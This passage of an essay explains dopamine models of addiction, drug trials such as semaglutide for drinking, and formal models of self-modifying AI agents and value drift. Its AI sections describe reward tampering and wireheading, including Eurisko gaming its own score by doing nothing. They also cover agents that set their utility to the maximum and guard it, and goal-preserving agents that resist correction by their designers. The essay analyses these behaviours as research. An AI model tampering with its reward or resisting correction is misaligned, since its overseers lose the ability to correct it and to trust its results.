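The error never falls below D, however high the expectation climbs. If a drug has D = 1 and there is no other reward, the error is 1 on every trial, so V rises by 0.1 each time.

| Trials | Value of ordinary reward (R = 1) | Value of drug (D = 1, R = 0) |
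|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.99997 | 10 |

The brain in this model has no way to find out that the dopamine burst carries no news.

Redish's simulated drug was subtler than this one, with an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of only 0.025. At our learning rate, the first 36 doses would raise its value to about 1, much as an ordinary reward would. After that, each dose would add 0.0025, so doubling the value would take about 400 more. This fits the usual course of addiction, in which people start using a drug because it is rewarding and become compulsive users much later.

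In the model, a large enough alternative can still win out over the drug, because the simulated agent chooses between actions according to their relative values. Real users behave this way too. People choosing between cocaine and money take less cocaine when they are offered more money. Some clinics pay patients in vouchers for staying off drugs, and the model predicts that vouchers will work best early on, before the drug's value has climbed too far. It also predicts that cocaine will keep producing a dopamine burst after an animal has learned to expect it, so there should be one burst at the cue and another at the drug. Experimenters have recorded both in rats, though *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling as an addiction, calls the human tests more equivocal.

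Redish thought it highly unlikely that values rise forever, because the brain adapts to drugs. He tried a version of the model in which every dose makes dopamine 1 per cent less effective. The value of our imaginary drug would then level off near 10. But dopamine would also become less effective for ordinary rewards, so food and company would be worth less and less to the user.

### Evidence against the model

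As one test of his theory, Redish predicted that blocking, a standard effect in animal learning, would not occur with cocaine or other drugs of abuse. In a blocking experiment, a rat first learns that a tone means food. The experimenter then presents the tone together with a light, followed by the same food. The rat learns little or nothing about the light, because the tone already predicted the food and there was no prediction error to learn from. If cocaine always produces an error, a rat given cocaine instead of food should learn about the light as well.

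But *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, which sets out a rival model, points out that blocking does occur with drug rewards. Expectation must therefore cancel at least much of the surge. If it cancelled the whole surge, the error would be D − V, the value would settle at D, and a drug would just be a large ordinary reward. The surge may instead shrink as the user comes to expect it, but never quite disappear.

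The rival paper's second objection is that Redish's equation makes a first-time user as indifferent to harm as a long-term addict. Suppose a dose with D = 1 comes with a punishment worth −5. The first term in the rule is then −4 or lower, so the rule uses the larger term, D, and the drug's value still rises by 0.1 despite the punishment. But animals ignore punishment only after a long history of taking the drug. In the rival model, early use is controlled by an abstract level of decision-making that still responds to punishment, and more habitual levels take over later.

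Gambling is also a problem for Redish's account, because it involves no drug. *Disordered gambling* notes that the account makes addiction a special effect of chemicals that stimulate dopamine from outside. The Parkinson's patients don't fit well either. In the model, the extra value attaches to whatever the person did just before the dopamine surge, which should be swallowing the tablet. Some patients do overuse their medication, 9.4 per cent in the European survey, but more binge on food or shop compulsively.

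Redish later broadened his account to treat addiction as a family of failures in several decision-making systems, some of which need no dopamine surge. For instance, people and animals tend to value a delayed reward at r / (1 + kd), where r is its size, d is the delay and k measures impatience. Let k be 1 per day, and suppose a smoker must choose between a cigarette worth 5 and a clear head three days later worth 10. Ten days before the cigarette is available, it is worth 5/11, or 0.45, and the clear head is worth 10/14, or 0.71, so the smoker sincerely plans to abstain. When the cigarette is in hand, it is worth 5 and the clear head 2.5, so the smoker abandons the plan without having learned anything new or changed their mind about health.

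Redish admits that computational models have paid little attention to people who keep using a drug while saying that they want to stop, partly because rats can't report wanting to stop. The learned value in his model is closer to wanting than to liking, and it isn't a considered judgement. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, accept that dopamine is central to addiction and that people can't control their dopamine system by an act of will. They argue that people may still control how it affects their actions, just as they can't choose what they see but can choose how to respond.

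### Stimulants for studying

Students and professionals who want to think better sometimes take methylphenidate (Ritalin) or modafinil, a treatment for excessive sleepiness. Both act on the same circuits as drugs of abuse. Methylphenidate slows the removal of dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells, as cocaine does, and modafinil does the same more weakly. The main difference is that a swallowed tablet raises dopamine over an hour or so, while smoked cocaine does it in seconds. In Redish's terms, the tablet should have a small D, if any.

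A drug can alter motivation without being addictive. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* describes rats that had to change their choices when the rewards switched. They did this badly when given cocaine or d-amphetamine, a stimulant prescribed for attention deficit disorder. The researchers fitted a learning model with separate learning rates for wins and losses. The drugs sharply reduced learning from losses and left learning from wins unchanged.

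Suppose an approach with a learned value of 1 suddenly stops working. At a loss rate of 0.1, ten failures in a row bring its value down to 0.35. If a drug cut the loss rate to 0.02, a figure chosen only for illustration, the value would still be 0.82. A researcher in this state would feel motivated and work long hours, perhaps on an idea she should already have dropped. The same imbalance might help explain why some Parkinson's patients keep returning to the casino, if a constant artificial signal hides the dips in dopamine that normally follow a loss.

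We can't assume that methylphenidate or modafinil does this to healthy people at ordinary doses, because rats on cocaine are a poor guide to a student with a prescription. But tests of attention and memory could easily miss such an effect, since someone may concentrate better and still be slower to give up on a bad idea. It is harder to study whether taking these drugs for years also changes what people care about.

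### Semaglutide and the wish to drink less

Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that reduces appetite. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* recounts how researchers became interested in its effect on alcohol use after patients who took such drugs for their weight or blood sugar unexpectedly lost interest in drinking. Here too, a medicine for the body had changed what people wanted, but many of these patients were pleased.

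The trial with the clearest result is *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026). In it, 108 people with obesity who had sought help for their drinking received weekly injections, half of them semaglutide and half salt water. Everyone could also have up to ten sessions of therapy. At the start, they drank heavily (at least 60 grams of alcohol a day for men and 48 for women) on about 17 days in 30. After 26 weeks, this had fallen to about 5 days with semaglutide and 9 with placebo. Scores on a 30-point craving scale fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo. A blood marker of alcohol use fell with semaglutide and stayed level with placebo, so the difference wasn't only in what people reported.

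Participants wore blindfolds and headphones during the injections so that the click of the semaglutide pen wouldn't reveal which treatment they were getting. Many could probably guess anyway, because nausea affected 57 per cent of the semaglutide group and 7 per cent of the placebo group. Five people on placebo dropped out because they had got semaglutide elsewhere. Klausen and colleagues collected no data on drinking after week 26, so it is unclear whether the effect outlasts the injections.

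AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports on a smaller trial of semaglutide tablets, in which Joseph Schacht and colleagues at the University of Colorado gave 50 adults either the drug or a placebo for eight weeks. The trial missed its main target because semaglutide did not significantly reduce craving when the researchers exposed participants to reminders of alcohol in the clinic. In daily life, however, participants on the drug reported less craving and fewer heavy drinking days.

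It is unclear whether semaglutide reduces drinking by changing desire. People might drink less because alcohol makes them feel sick, or as a by-product of losing weight. In Klausen's trial, those who lost more weight on semaglutide also cut their heavy drinking more. But the two groups in Schacht's trial hardly differed in weight change, and Klausen and colleagues point out that the nausea mostly passed while the effect on drinking lasted. The lower craving scores also suggest that people wanted alcohol less, though feeling ill can also make someone want a drink less.

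If semaglutide does reduce desire, it gave Klausen's participants a change they had asked for, since they had come to the clinic to reduce, control or stop their drinking. In the terms used for the imaginary doctor who plays video games, the drug would have weakened a shallow preference that conflicted with a deep one. A person's motives can therefore change a good deal without going against what they cared about most before.

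Semaglutide can also reduce drinking in people who aren't trying to drink less. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, recruited 48 drinkers and excluded anyone who was trying to cut down. After eight weeks of low doses, the researchers offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory for two hours. Among the 25 with complete results, those on semaglutide drank less. Over the whole trial, the drug reduced craving and how much people drank on the days they drank, but they drank on just as many days as before. Participants had volunteered for a trial about alcohol, so the change can't have been a complete surprise. But someone who takes semaglutide to lose weight, and who loves long evenings over wine with friends, might reasonably count the same change as a loss.

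A drug that weakened desire in general would leave almost anyone worse off. The trials offer some reassurance. Hendershot and colleagues found no effect on depression scores, and in Klausen's trial people on semaglutide reported a slightly larger improvement in psychological health than people on placebo. But a scientist could feel well and score normally on both scales while being a little less eager to get to the laboratory.

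## A formal model of agents that can rewrite their goals

The people who began to gamble while taking Parkinson's medication did not choose to want to gamble, but someone who could edit their own brain would have to choose such a change in advance. Artificial intelligence researchers have asked since about 2008 whether a rational agent would accept a change to its goals, because a program that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite its goals. Their models leave out nearly everything specific to brains, but this makes it easier to see which assumptions lead an agent to accept the change and which lead it to refuse.

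### Omohundro's case for goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put *The Basic AI Drives* online in 2007 and presented it at a conference in Memphis the following March. He argued that almost every sufficiently advanced system will protect its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. An agent benefits from making its software faster for the rest of its existence, but a mistaken change to its goal will make it act badly, by its present standards, for just as long. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his Memphis presentation, he imagines a malicious arsonist suggesting to a book-loving agent that it adopt the goal of burning books. If the agent foresaw the effect, it would guard against the arsonist to protect the books.

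The argument doesn't depend on what the goal is, so goal preservation still appears on lists of aims that almost any intelligent agent would share, as in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that the argument covers only final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. The doctor was therefore free to switch from a failed drug to gene therapy.

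Omohundro applied the same reasoning to wireheading. A chess robot might count its wins in a memory register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and increase the number directly, much as the rats pressed their levers. But if its goal is to win games of chess, increasing the number doesn't help.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might have a strange goal about its own goals, such as maximising the time its utility function is zero. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save memory. Or it might adopt a taste for revenge and let its enemies see this, so that they leave it alone. He credited this last idea to Carl Shulman.

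Exceptions are more common among humans. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love it. This person foresees that their final goals will change and goes ahead anyway. Bostrom suggests that they may already value becoming someone who cares about another person, or may want the experience of being a parent, which includes the change. Under either explanation, adopting the new goal serves a goal the person already has.

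### Agents that falsify what they see

An agent could also cheat without changing its goals, by falsifying its own observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau call any device that does this a delusion box. The simulated clinic in which every patient recovers would be a delusion box for the doctor. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use one. All four learn and plan better than any real computer could, and they differ mainly in their goals.

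The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which it receives as part of its observations. It therefore sets the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau work out how confident the agent must be that the box exists before it does this. Let P be the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward the agent would get by ignoring it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), assuming that a world with no box would give the full reward of 1. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is two thirds if r is 0.5 and about 91 per cent if r is 0.9, so an agent that does well without the box needs more confidence to use it, but will still use it once P is high enough.

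The goal-seeking agent uses the box to show itself that it has reached its goal, if this is quicker than reaching it. The prediction-seeking agent wants to guess its next observation correctly, so it feeds itself a predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it gains from observations it couldn't have predicted and can't learn about the world from observations it created itself.

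Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that it can still reason and receive information. They then suppose that the world can damage the agent's code. An agent with a box already has all the reward it can get, so in the case they analyse it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is survival. The woman with the thalamic electrode, by contrast, neglected her own body. The human reward system apparently doesn't make people weigh future stimulation as carefully as this agent does, though a more intelligent person with the same craving might protect the supply better.

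As a remedy, Bill Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent's utility should depend on its model of the outside world and not directly on its observations. A doctor whose goals work this way wants her patients to live, so she would not settle for a simulation of healthy patients, because she knows the real ones would still be ill. The remedy relies on an accurate model, but Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has more urgent problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

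### Three ways to value the future

An agent that cares about the real world might still edit itself into one that doesn't. Something like this happened to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. Eurisko could change its own heuristics and goals. Lenat often found in the morning that, during the night, it had set the value of making no errors as high as that of making discoveries, and had then avoided errors by doing nothing (quoted in Yampolskiy, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, 2014). He solved the problem by moving the scoring code to where Eurisko couldn't edit it.

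In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent would make such an edit. At each step t in their model, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which is what it observes. The history h lists the actions and percepts so far. The agent's policy, π, is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Its belief, ρ, gives the probability of each possible next percept. Its utility function, u, scores each history from 0 to 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less.

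To let the agent edit itself, Everitt and colleagues split each action into two parts:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Here ǎₜ is what the agent does in the world, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function that it will have at the next step. An agent that doesn't want to change chooses uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. If it does change, it will afterwards follow whichever policy best serves the new function. (In another version of the model, the agent picks its next policy πₜ₊₁ directly, with similar results.)

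The value of an action, Q, is the expected score for the present step plus γ times the value V of everything that follows:

Q = E[u + γV]

This formula leaves two things open. The agent could score the future by its present utility function or by the ones it will have later. It could also predict that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, or recognise that an edit will put a different policy in charge. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that settle these matters differently. Written out over all future steps, their formulas are:

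| Agent | Value of taking action aₜ after history h |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Qʰᵉ(haₜ) = Eⁱᵍ[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(ȟₖ) ] |
| Ignorant | Qⁱᵍ(haₜ) = Eⁱᵍ[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(ȟₖ) ] |
| Realistic | Qʳᵉ(haₜ) = Eʳᵉ[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(ȟₖ) ] |

Σ adds up the scores for every step k from the present step t onwards, and γᵏ⁻ᵗ is the discount for a step k − t steps ahead. ȟₖ is the history through step k, with edits left out. Eⁱᵍ averages over the futures the agent would expect if its present policy kept choosing its actions. Eʳᵉ averages over the futures it would expect if each edit changed its later actions, as edits really do.

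The hedonistic agent scores each step k by uₖ₊₁, the utility function it adopts at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents score every step by uₜ, the utility function they have now. Of these two, only the realistic agent foresees how an edit would change its behaviour.

### The doctor's choice in numbers

Suppose the doctor has ten years of work left and values each year of research on Huntington's disease at 10. A surgeon offers to edit her goals so that she would score every year at 50, whatever happened. She would then have no reason to do research, and her years would achieve nothing that she values now. We leave out discounting to keep the arithmetic simple.

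| How she values the future | Keep working | Accept the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 500 | accepts |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | has no preference |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | refuses |

If she is hedonistic, she judges each future by the standards she will have then, so editing scores 500 and not editing scores 100. If she is realistic, she judges the edited years by her present standards, and they are worth nothing. If she is ignorant, she expects to go on doing research either way, so the edit seems to make no difference.

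Everitt and colleagues' scale runs from 0 to 1, but dividing every number by 50 to fit it leaves the choices unchanged. Discounting doesn't change them either. With γ = 0.9, the hedonistic comparison becomes about 326 against 65, and the realistic one becomes 0 against 65.

### What Everitt and colleagues proved

They prove that always choosing the utility function u = 1, which gives every possible history the maximum score, is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent. The total score is then 1 / (1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. No policy can do better, because no step can score more than 1. Their example is an agent that is supposed to learn to win at chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1, and then only has to make sure nobody changes the setting back.

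The hedonistic agent predicts its future actions as if its policy would stay the same, but Everitt and colleagues note that the result also holds for a version that predicts its changed behaviour correctly, so poor foresight doesn't explain it. A hedonistic doctor could know that she would abandon her patients and still accept the surgeon's offer. Greater intelligence would improve her predictions, but it wouldn't by itself change which goals she used to judge them.

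An ignorant agent gives the same value to any two actions that differ only in how they modify the agent, so it might damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer, which changes its future policy just as new code would. The doctor whose ten upgrades unexpectedly took away her sympathy was ignorant in this sense, even if she was brilliant at medicine.

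If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it gives itself will also choose optimal actions by the standard of its original utility function, u₁. Suppose the agent considers switching to a policy that would choose a worse action, by the standard of u₁, after some possible percept. Because the agent gives every percept at least a small chance of occurring, switching would lower its expected score. Keeping its current policy would avoid that loss, so an optimal agent will not switch. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

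The agent may still edit itself, for instance to compute faster, if it will go on making equally good choices. Hibbard had already shown that an agent won't change its utility function if it edits itself only for a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, and their agent stays safe even if it chooses at random between equally good options.

### The assumptions behind the safe result

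Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what each edit would do to it, though they say later work should relax this assumption. They also assume that nobody else can edit the agent, and that neither its utility function nor its observations depend on the edits themselves. So the agent can't want to have particular goals, and other people can't see an edit and react to it before it affects what the agent does.

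These last conditions exclude most of the exceptions to goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom described. A taste for revenge deters enemies only if they can detect it. The future parent who wants to become a loving person has a goal about their own goals, as do people who would like to be braver or less jealous. Such wishes are a large part of why anyone would want to edit their motives. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a rational person would refuse a pill that made them less jealous.

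The theorem also doesn't rule out the delusion box. A realistic chess agent won't set its utility to 1, but if its goal is the reward it observes, it may alter the chess program so that it always reports a win. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats these as two problems that need separate solutions. In the first, the agent tampers with whatever turns information into reward, and the paper gives the rats' and patients' electrodes as examples. In the second, the agent tampers with the information itself, as in the simulated clinic. To be safe from both, the doctor would have to judge the future by her present goals, and those goals would have to be about real patients.

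### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

Omohundro argued that rational agents would try to preserve their goals, whatever those goals were. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires this. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but argue that an agent that drops the goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She didn't fail to pursue her goal on Monday, because nobody offered her cake, or on Tuesday, because she no longer had the goal.

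An online critic of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied with a case adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is skipping a step necessary to get one.

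The critic's answer is convincing if wanting a blue wall means wanting the wall to be blue on the second day, whatever Marian wants by then. Most human goals seem to be like this. The doctor wants her patients to live, and ceasing to care about them would not keep them alive. But the philosophers are right that having goals of this kind is an additional fact about the agent. The hedonistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model makes no mistake in its calculations when it rewrites its goal, and defining rationality as choosing effective means does not require it to use the realistic formula instead.

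### Tomasik's argument and the objections

Even if rationality doesn't require an agent to refuse wireheading, capable agents may refuse it in practice. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) argues that most agents either don't know how to wirehead or understand it well enough to see that it would defeat their goals. A simple animal can't reach its own reward circuits, though it may stumble on a drug. A more sophisticated agent has beliefs about the world and wants the world to be a certain way. When it considers faking its reward, it predicts that it would stop improving the world afterwards, and it counts this as a loss. Tomasik suggests that the crucial difference is whether the agent evaluates an action with its current goals or with the goals it will have afterwards. The same difference separates Everitt and colleagues' realistic and hedonistic agents.

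Tomasik uses a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would make you believe that you, your family and the world were all perfectly happy. He represents a parent's utility as their own happiness plus half the happiness of each child. Suppose a mother and her two children are each at 6 out of 10, so her utility is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. The machine would raise her happiness to 10, but without her care each child would fall to 1. Her utility would then be 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11, so she should refuse. Someone who cared only about their own happiness would compare 10 with 6 and plug in, so the argument gives a reason to refuse only to people who want something besides feeling good.

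Tomasik is unsure of his conclusion. He had heard of real AI systems that wireheaded themselves, and he thinks an agent might do so by accident, because of a false belief or an edit with an unexpected effect. When he asked the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber whether AIs would wirehead, Schmidhuber answered that the survivors would be those that didn't. That may be true of a population over many generations, and Tomasik believes evolution has made animals less responsive to drugs they often encounter. But such selection wouldn't protect the first person to use a new kind of electrode, especially in a society rich enough to keep them fed.

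Yampolskiy objects that no real agent can predict the effects of an edit perfectly. An agent that judged edits correctly 99 per cent of the time but made trillions of decisions a second would go astray immediately. This example exaggerates the danger, because few of those decisions would be about editing its goals, and some of the errors would be refusals of harmless edits. A person who considered one upgrade a year, with the same accuracy and independent errors, would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a mistake, although no neurologist today could promise anything close to 99 per cent accuracy.

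Schmidhuber's own design for a self-improving program, the Gödel machine, avoids this problem by rewriting itself only when it has proved that the change is useful by its present goals. A person can't get such a proof about their own brain, so they have to gamble. Suppose an upgrade would double the doctor's research output to 20 a year, but with probability p it would also end her interest in her patients. By her present goals, the upgrade is worth 200 × (1 − p), compared with 100 for staying as she is, so she should accept it if p is below one half. A realistic agent may therefore take a large risk with its goals, and sometimes lose them, without making any mistake in its reasoning.

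Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood itself might conclude that its real aim is to fulfil goals in general, and swap its present goal for an easier one. This is less persuasive, because a doctor can recognise that her brain is a machine for pursuing goals without coming to want easy goals, just as she can know that evolution shaped her to have children without wanting any. An agent that did want to fulfil goals in general would be the same as the hedonistic agent already described.

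Some people take drugs that they expect to become addicted to, which seems to conflict with the claim that capable agents refuse to wirehead. Yampolskiy explains this by arguing that people have no fixed utility function, and that someone without a serious purpose has little to lose. He believes that strong commitment to a goal protects people, and that someone who wouldn't give up their goal for anything is immune to wireheading. The last claim is nearly true by definition, and it applies only when people get to consider whether to wirehead. The Parkinson's patients may have been devoted to their families, but they thought they were accepting a treatment for stiffness.

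### Which agent a person resembles

People often reason like the realistic agent. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Hibbard observes that most people avoid drugs they know would powerfully change how they evaluate their goals. They usually don't deny that heroin feels good, or that an addict wants it more than anything. But they judge the addict's life by their current goals, so they refuse the drug, and many won't try it even once.

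At other times people reason more like the hedonistic agent. Somebody who takes a dull but well-paid job because "you get used to it" is counting on a future self with lower standards. The future parent may be doing the same when they trust friends who promise that everything will feel different once the baby comes. Herd and colleagues argued that people foresee the results of only some of their decisions, so we shouldn't expect one formula to fit anyone all the time.

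People also differ from all three agents. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the utility function stays the same unless the agent chooses a new one, but a human brain keeps adjusting its values after every reward, whether or not the person approves. The realistic doctor might refuse permanent electrodes by 100 to 0 and then agree to a month of stimulation for back pain. Suppose that by the end of the month her reward system has raised the value she places on a year of pressing the switch to 12. She still judges the future by her present goals, but the rule that protected her research now leads her to choose the switch, by 120 to 100.

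A realistic agent that understood its own brain would foresee this too, and would refuse the month of treatment or ask somebody else to hold the controls. The German patient's neurologist had that role when he declined to turn up the voltage. Taking this precaution requires knowing in advance that the treatment affects motives, which neither the woman with the thalamic electrode nor the early patients on dopamine agonists had reason to expect. Even a careful person is like the ignorant agent when facing side effects that nobody has discovered yet.

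Enhancement that made people more like the realistic agent would also have drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal. If it is supposed to learn better values by changing its utility function, it will want to switch the learning off. A slaveholder who reasoned this way would avoid any book or friendship that might turn him into an abolitionist, unless he already had doubts about slavery that he wanted to settle.

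## Gandhi and the pills: many small changes to one's values

The reasoning that protects the slaveholder's bad values when he avoids dangerous books also protects good values. In Yudkowsky's standard example, someone offers Mohandas Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. As *preference stability* explains, Gandhi will refuse if he knows what the pill does, because he now thinks murder is bad and expects that he would commit murders after taking it.

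On the forum LessWrong, erratio describes a narrower pill that makes murder seem acceptable to Gandhi but leaves his other values alone, and asks whether anything could persuade him to take it. An argument would have to appeal to something he already cares about, such as preventing a massacre that only someone willing to kill could stop.

Gandhi's choice is easy because he knows the pill's effect and the effect is enormous. A less capable mind may not understand what each change to itself would do, so it might be unable to find an upgrade that preserves its values even if it wants one. But even a Gandhi who understands every change can end up far from his original values if the changes are small enough.

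### A million dollars a pill

The essayist Scott Alexander altered the offer in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi would refuse the murder pill even for a million dollars, but someone offers him the same sum to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to kill by only 1 per cent. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's pacifism would not kill anybody, and he could give the money to a charity that saves lives. Gandhi accepts, and then gets the same offer again.

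Suppose the original Gandhi, after careful thought, would take at most five pills, because 95 per cent is the lowest level at which he feels sure he would keep to his ideals. After the fifth pill, a Gandhi with 95 per cent of the original's pacifism decides whether to take a sixth, and he thinks 90 per cent would be fine. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor 5 per cent more murderous than himself, the 95 per cent Gandhi takes five more pills, the 90 per cent Gandhi takes another five, and eventually he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

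An example with invented numbers shows why each later Gandhi accepts the next pill more readily. Suppose the charity does 10 units of good with each million. By the original Gandhi's standards, the first pill does 9.6 units of harm by making a future killing slightly more likely. Each further pill does 0.1 units more harm than the last, so he would take at most five. But each pill also takes a hundredth off the weight the next Gandhi gives to killing.

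| Pill | Good done by the money | Harm by the original Gandhi's standards | Harm as the man choosing counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 10 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| 20th | 10 | 11.5 | 9.3 |
| 50th | 10 | 14.5 | 7.4 |

The pills become more dangerous yet look like better bargains to Gandhi, but only while his concern falls faster than the danger rises. If the harm jumped to 12 units at the seventh pill, Gandhi at that point would count it as 11.3 and stop by himself. Alexander's example leads to a slide because he assumes that every version of Gandhi accepts a further 5 per cent change. Real people may reach a point where the next step frightens them.

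A Gandhi who reasoned like the realistic agent would foresee the whole sequence and might refuse even the first pill. This seems odd too, since he would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that nobody could detect in his actions.

### A limit fixed in advance

Alexander suggests that Gandhi should take five pills and make it hard to take a sixth. He could swear an oath or, if he didn't trust himself to keep it, give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth pill. Suppose the possessions are worth 5 units to him. The sixth pill would otherwise bring him a net gain of 0.4, but he would lose 5 by taking it, so he would refuse it. Even the fiftieth pill would bring a net gain of only 2.6.

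Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people who can't communicate settle on an option because it stands out. Here, those people are the same man at different times. Alexander gives an everyday example in which he plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem harmless, and they seem just as harmless at 12:10. If he committed to midnight early in the evening, he can see the choice as either stopping now or probably playing all night, and that prospect frightens him into stopping.

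Unlike midnight, five pills is not a natural stopping point, and Gandhi could easily find a reason why six would do just as well. The 95 per cent Gandhi would also want to set his own fence at 90. The possessions are better protection than the oath, because a pill that weakens his conscience about killing might also weaken his conscience about promises, but he will presumably still want his belongings. The friend also has to stay firm if Gandhi changes his mind, as the woman with the thalamic electrode did when she asked her family to limit her access to the stimulator and then demanded it back.

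### Three models of drift

The total effect of many small changes to a person's values depends on how the changes combine. The three models below illustrate this with simple numbers that are not estimates for real people.

| Model | After 100 changes | After 300 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Each change keeps 99 per cent of a value | 37 per cent left | 5 per cent left |
| Random changes of typical size 1 | typical distance 10 | typical distance 17 |
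| The same, with a tenth of the distance corrected each time | typical distance 2.3 | typical distance 2.3 |

In the first model, the share of the value left after n changes is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to half after 69 changes. But each of Alexander's pills, as a reader of his post called scmbradley pointed out, removes one percentage point of the original reluctance, not 1 per cent of what remains, so a hundred pills would leave none.

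Losses this small wouldn't explain the doctor who stopped caring about her patients. Ten upgrades that each kept 99 per cent of her concern would leave about 90 per cent of it. For only 5 per cent to survive ten upgrades, each would have to remove about a quarter of what remained, and she or her friends would have had a fair chance of noticing a loss that large. Slow drift is therefore mainly a danger for someone who changes very often or lives a very long time.

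In the second model, the changes go in random directions instead of all the same way. One upgrade might make the doctor a little more patient, and the next a little more ambitious. Because the changes partly cancel, the typical distance from the starting point (the square root of the average squared distance) after n changes of size 1 is √n. After 100 changes it is 10, compared with 100 if they all went in one direction. The distance still has no upper limit. If only one value can vary, it will return to its starting level again and again, but if many values vary independently, they will almost never all be back where they began at the same time.

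In the third model, a correction removes a tenth of the accumulated distance before each new random change. If d is the typical distance, each step turns d² into 0.81d² + 1. d² levels off at 1/0.19, or about 5.3, so d levels off at about 2.3. Even if every change moved the doctor's values by 1 in the same direction, the correction would stop the drift at a distance of 10 from her starting point.

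But the doctor has to correct toward her original values. Suppose she compares herself only with who she was before the latest upgrade and undoes a tenth of that change. After 100 upgrades the typical distance would be 9, hardly better than with no correction, and it would keep growing.

### What could supply the correction

Stopping a drug can help undo changes to a person's values, and it usually did for the Parkinson's patients. Friends can also help if they remember what someone used to care about and haven't changed in the same way themselves. A written statement of aims might help too, provided its author still feels bound by it.

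Inherited human nature may do more to correct drift. Moral and political fashions change, but people still love their children, resent unfairness and like sugar, and this limits how far a culture can move. One contributor to an online forum worries that technology could remove the limit, and asked readers for their "P(WEIRD)", the probability that, even if we build superintelligent AI whose goals match ours, human values will gradually mutate into something we would reject. The contributor's own estimate was roughly 50 per cent.

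In this scenario, people can edit their drives with gene editing, brain implants, and drugs that do for every desire what semaglutide does for appetite. When they approve a change after reflection, the AI helps them make it and then serves their new values, which include new opinions about what to change next. The writer compares this to a self-driving car that follows a weathervane fixed to its own front. Most people alive at each step support the next one. Yet the first generation, if shown the final result and given time to understand it, would say that everything worthwhile about human beings was gone.

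Readers raised several objections. One doubted that an AI on our side would go along with whatever people wanted at the moment, since it would know that people often don't know what they want. The writer replied that the AI would study human wishes in depth but would still have to take recent changes into account, just as a company can't keep selling the styles of fifty years ago.

Another reader distinguished ends from means. A racist who meets the people he despises and finds that he likes them has corrected a factual mistake, and the reader thought we should welcome such changes. But he or she thought changes in ultimate ends are almost always bad, so an AI should lock in ultimate ends immediately. The writer replied that human values aren't divided into ends and means this way. People pay hundreds of dollars a month for a drug that reduces their hunger, and many Christians want to become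 better Christians, which is a wish to change what they want.

A third reader asked what would keep the changes going, since people who revise their values only to remove contradictions should stop once none are left. The writer answered that fashion could. A craze for blue cheese passes today, but parents who could edit their children's genes might make the taste hereditary, and a later craze would start from that inherited taste.

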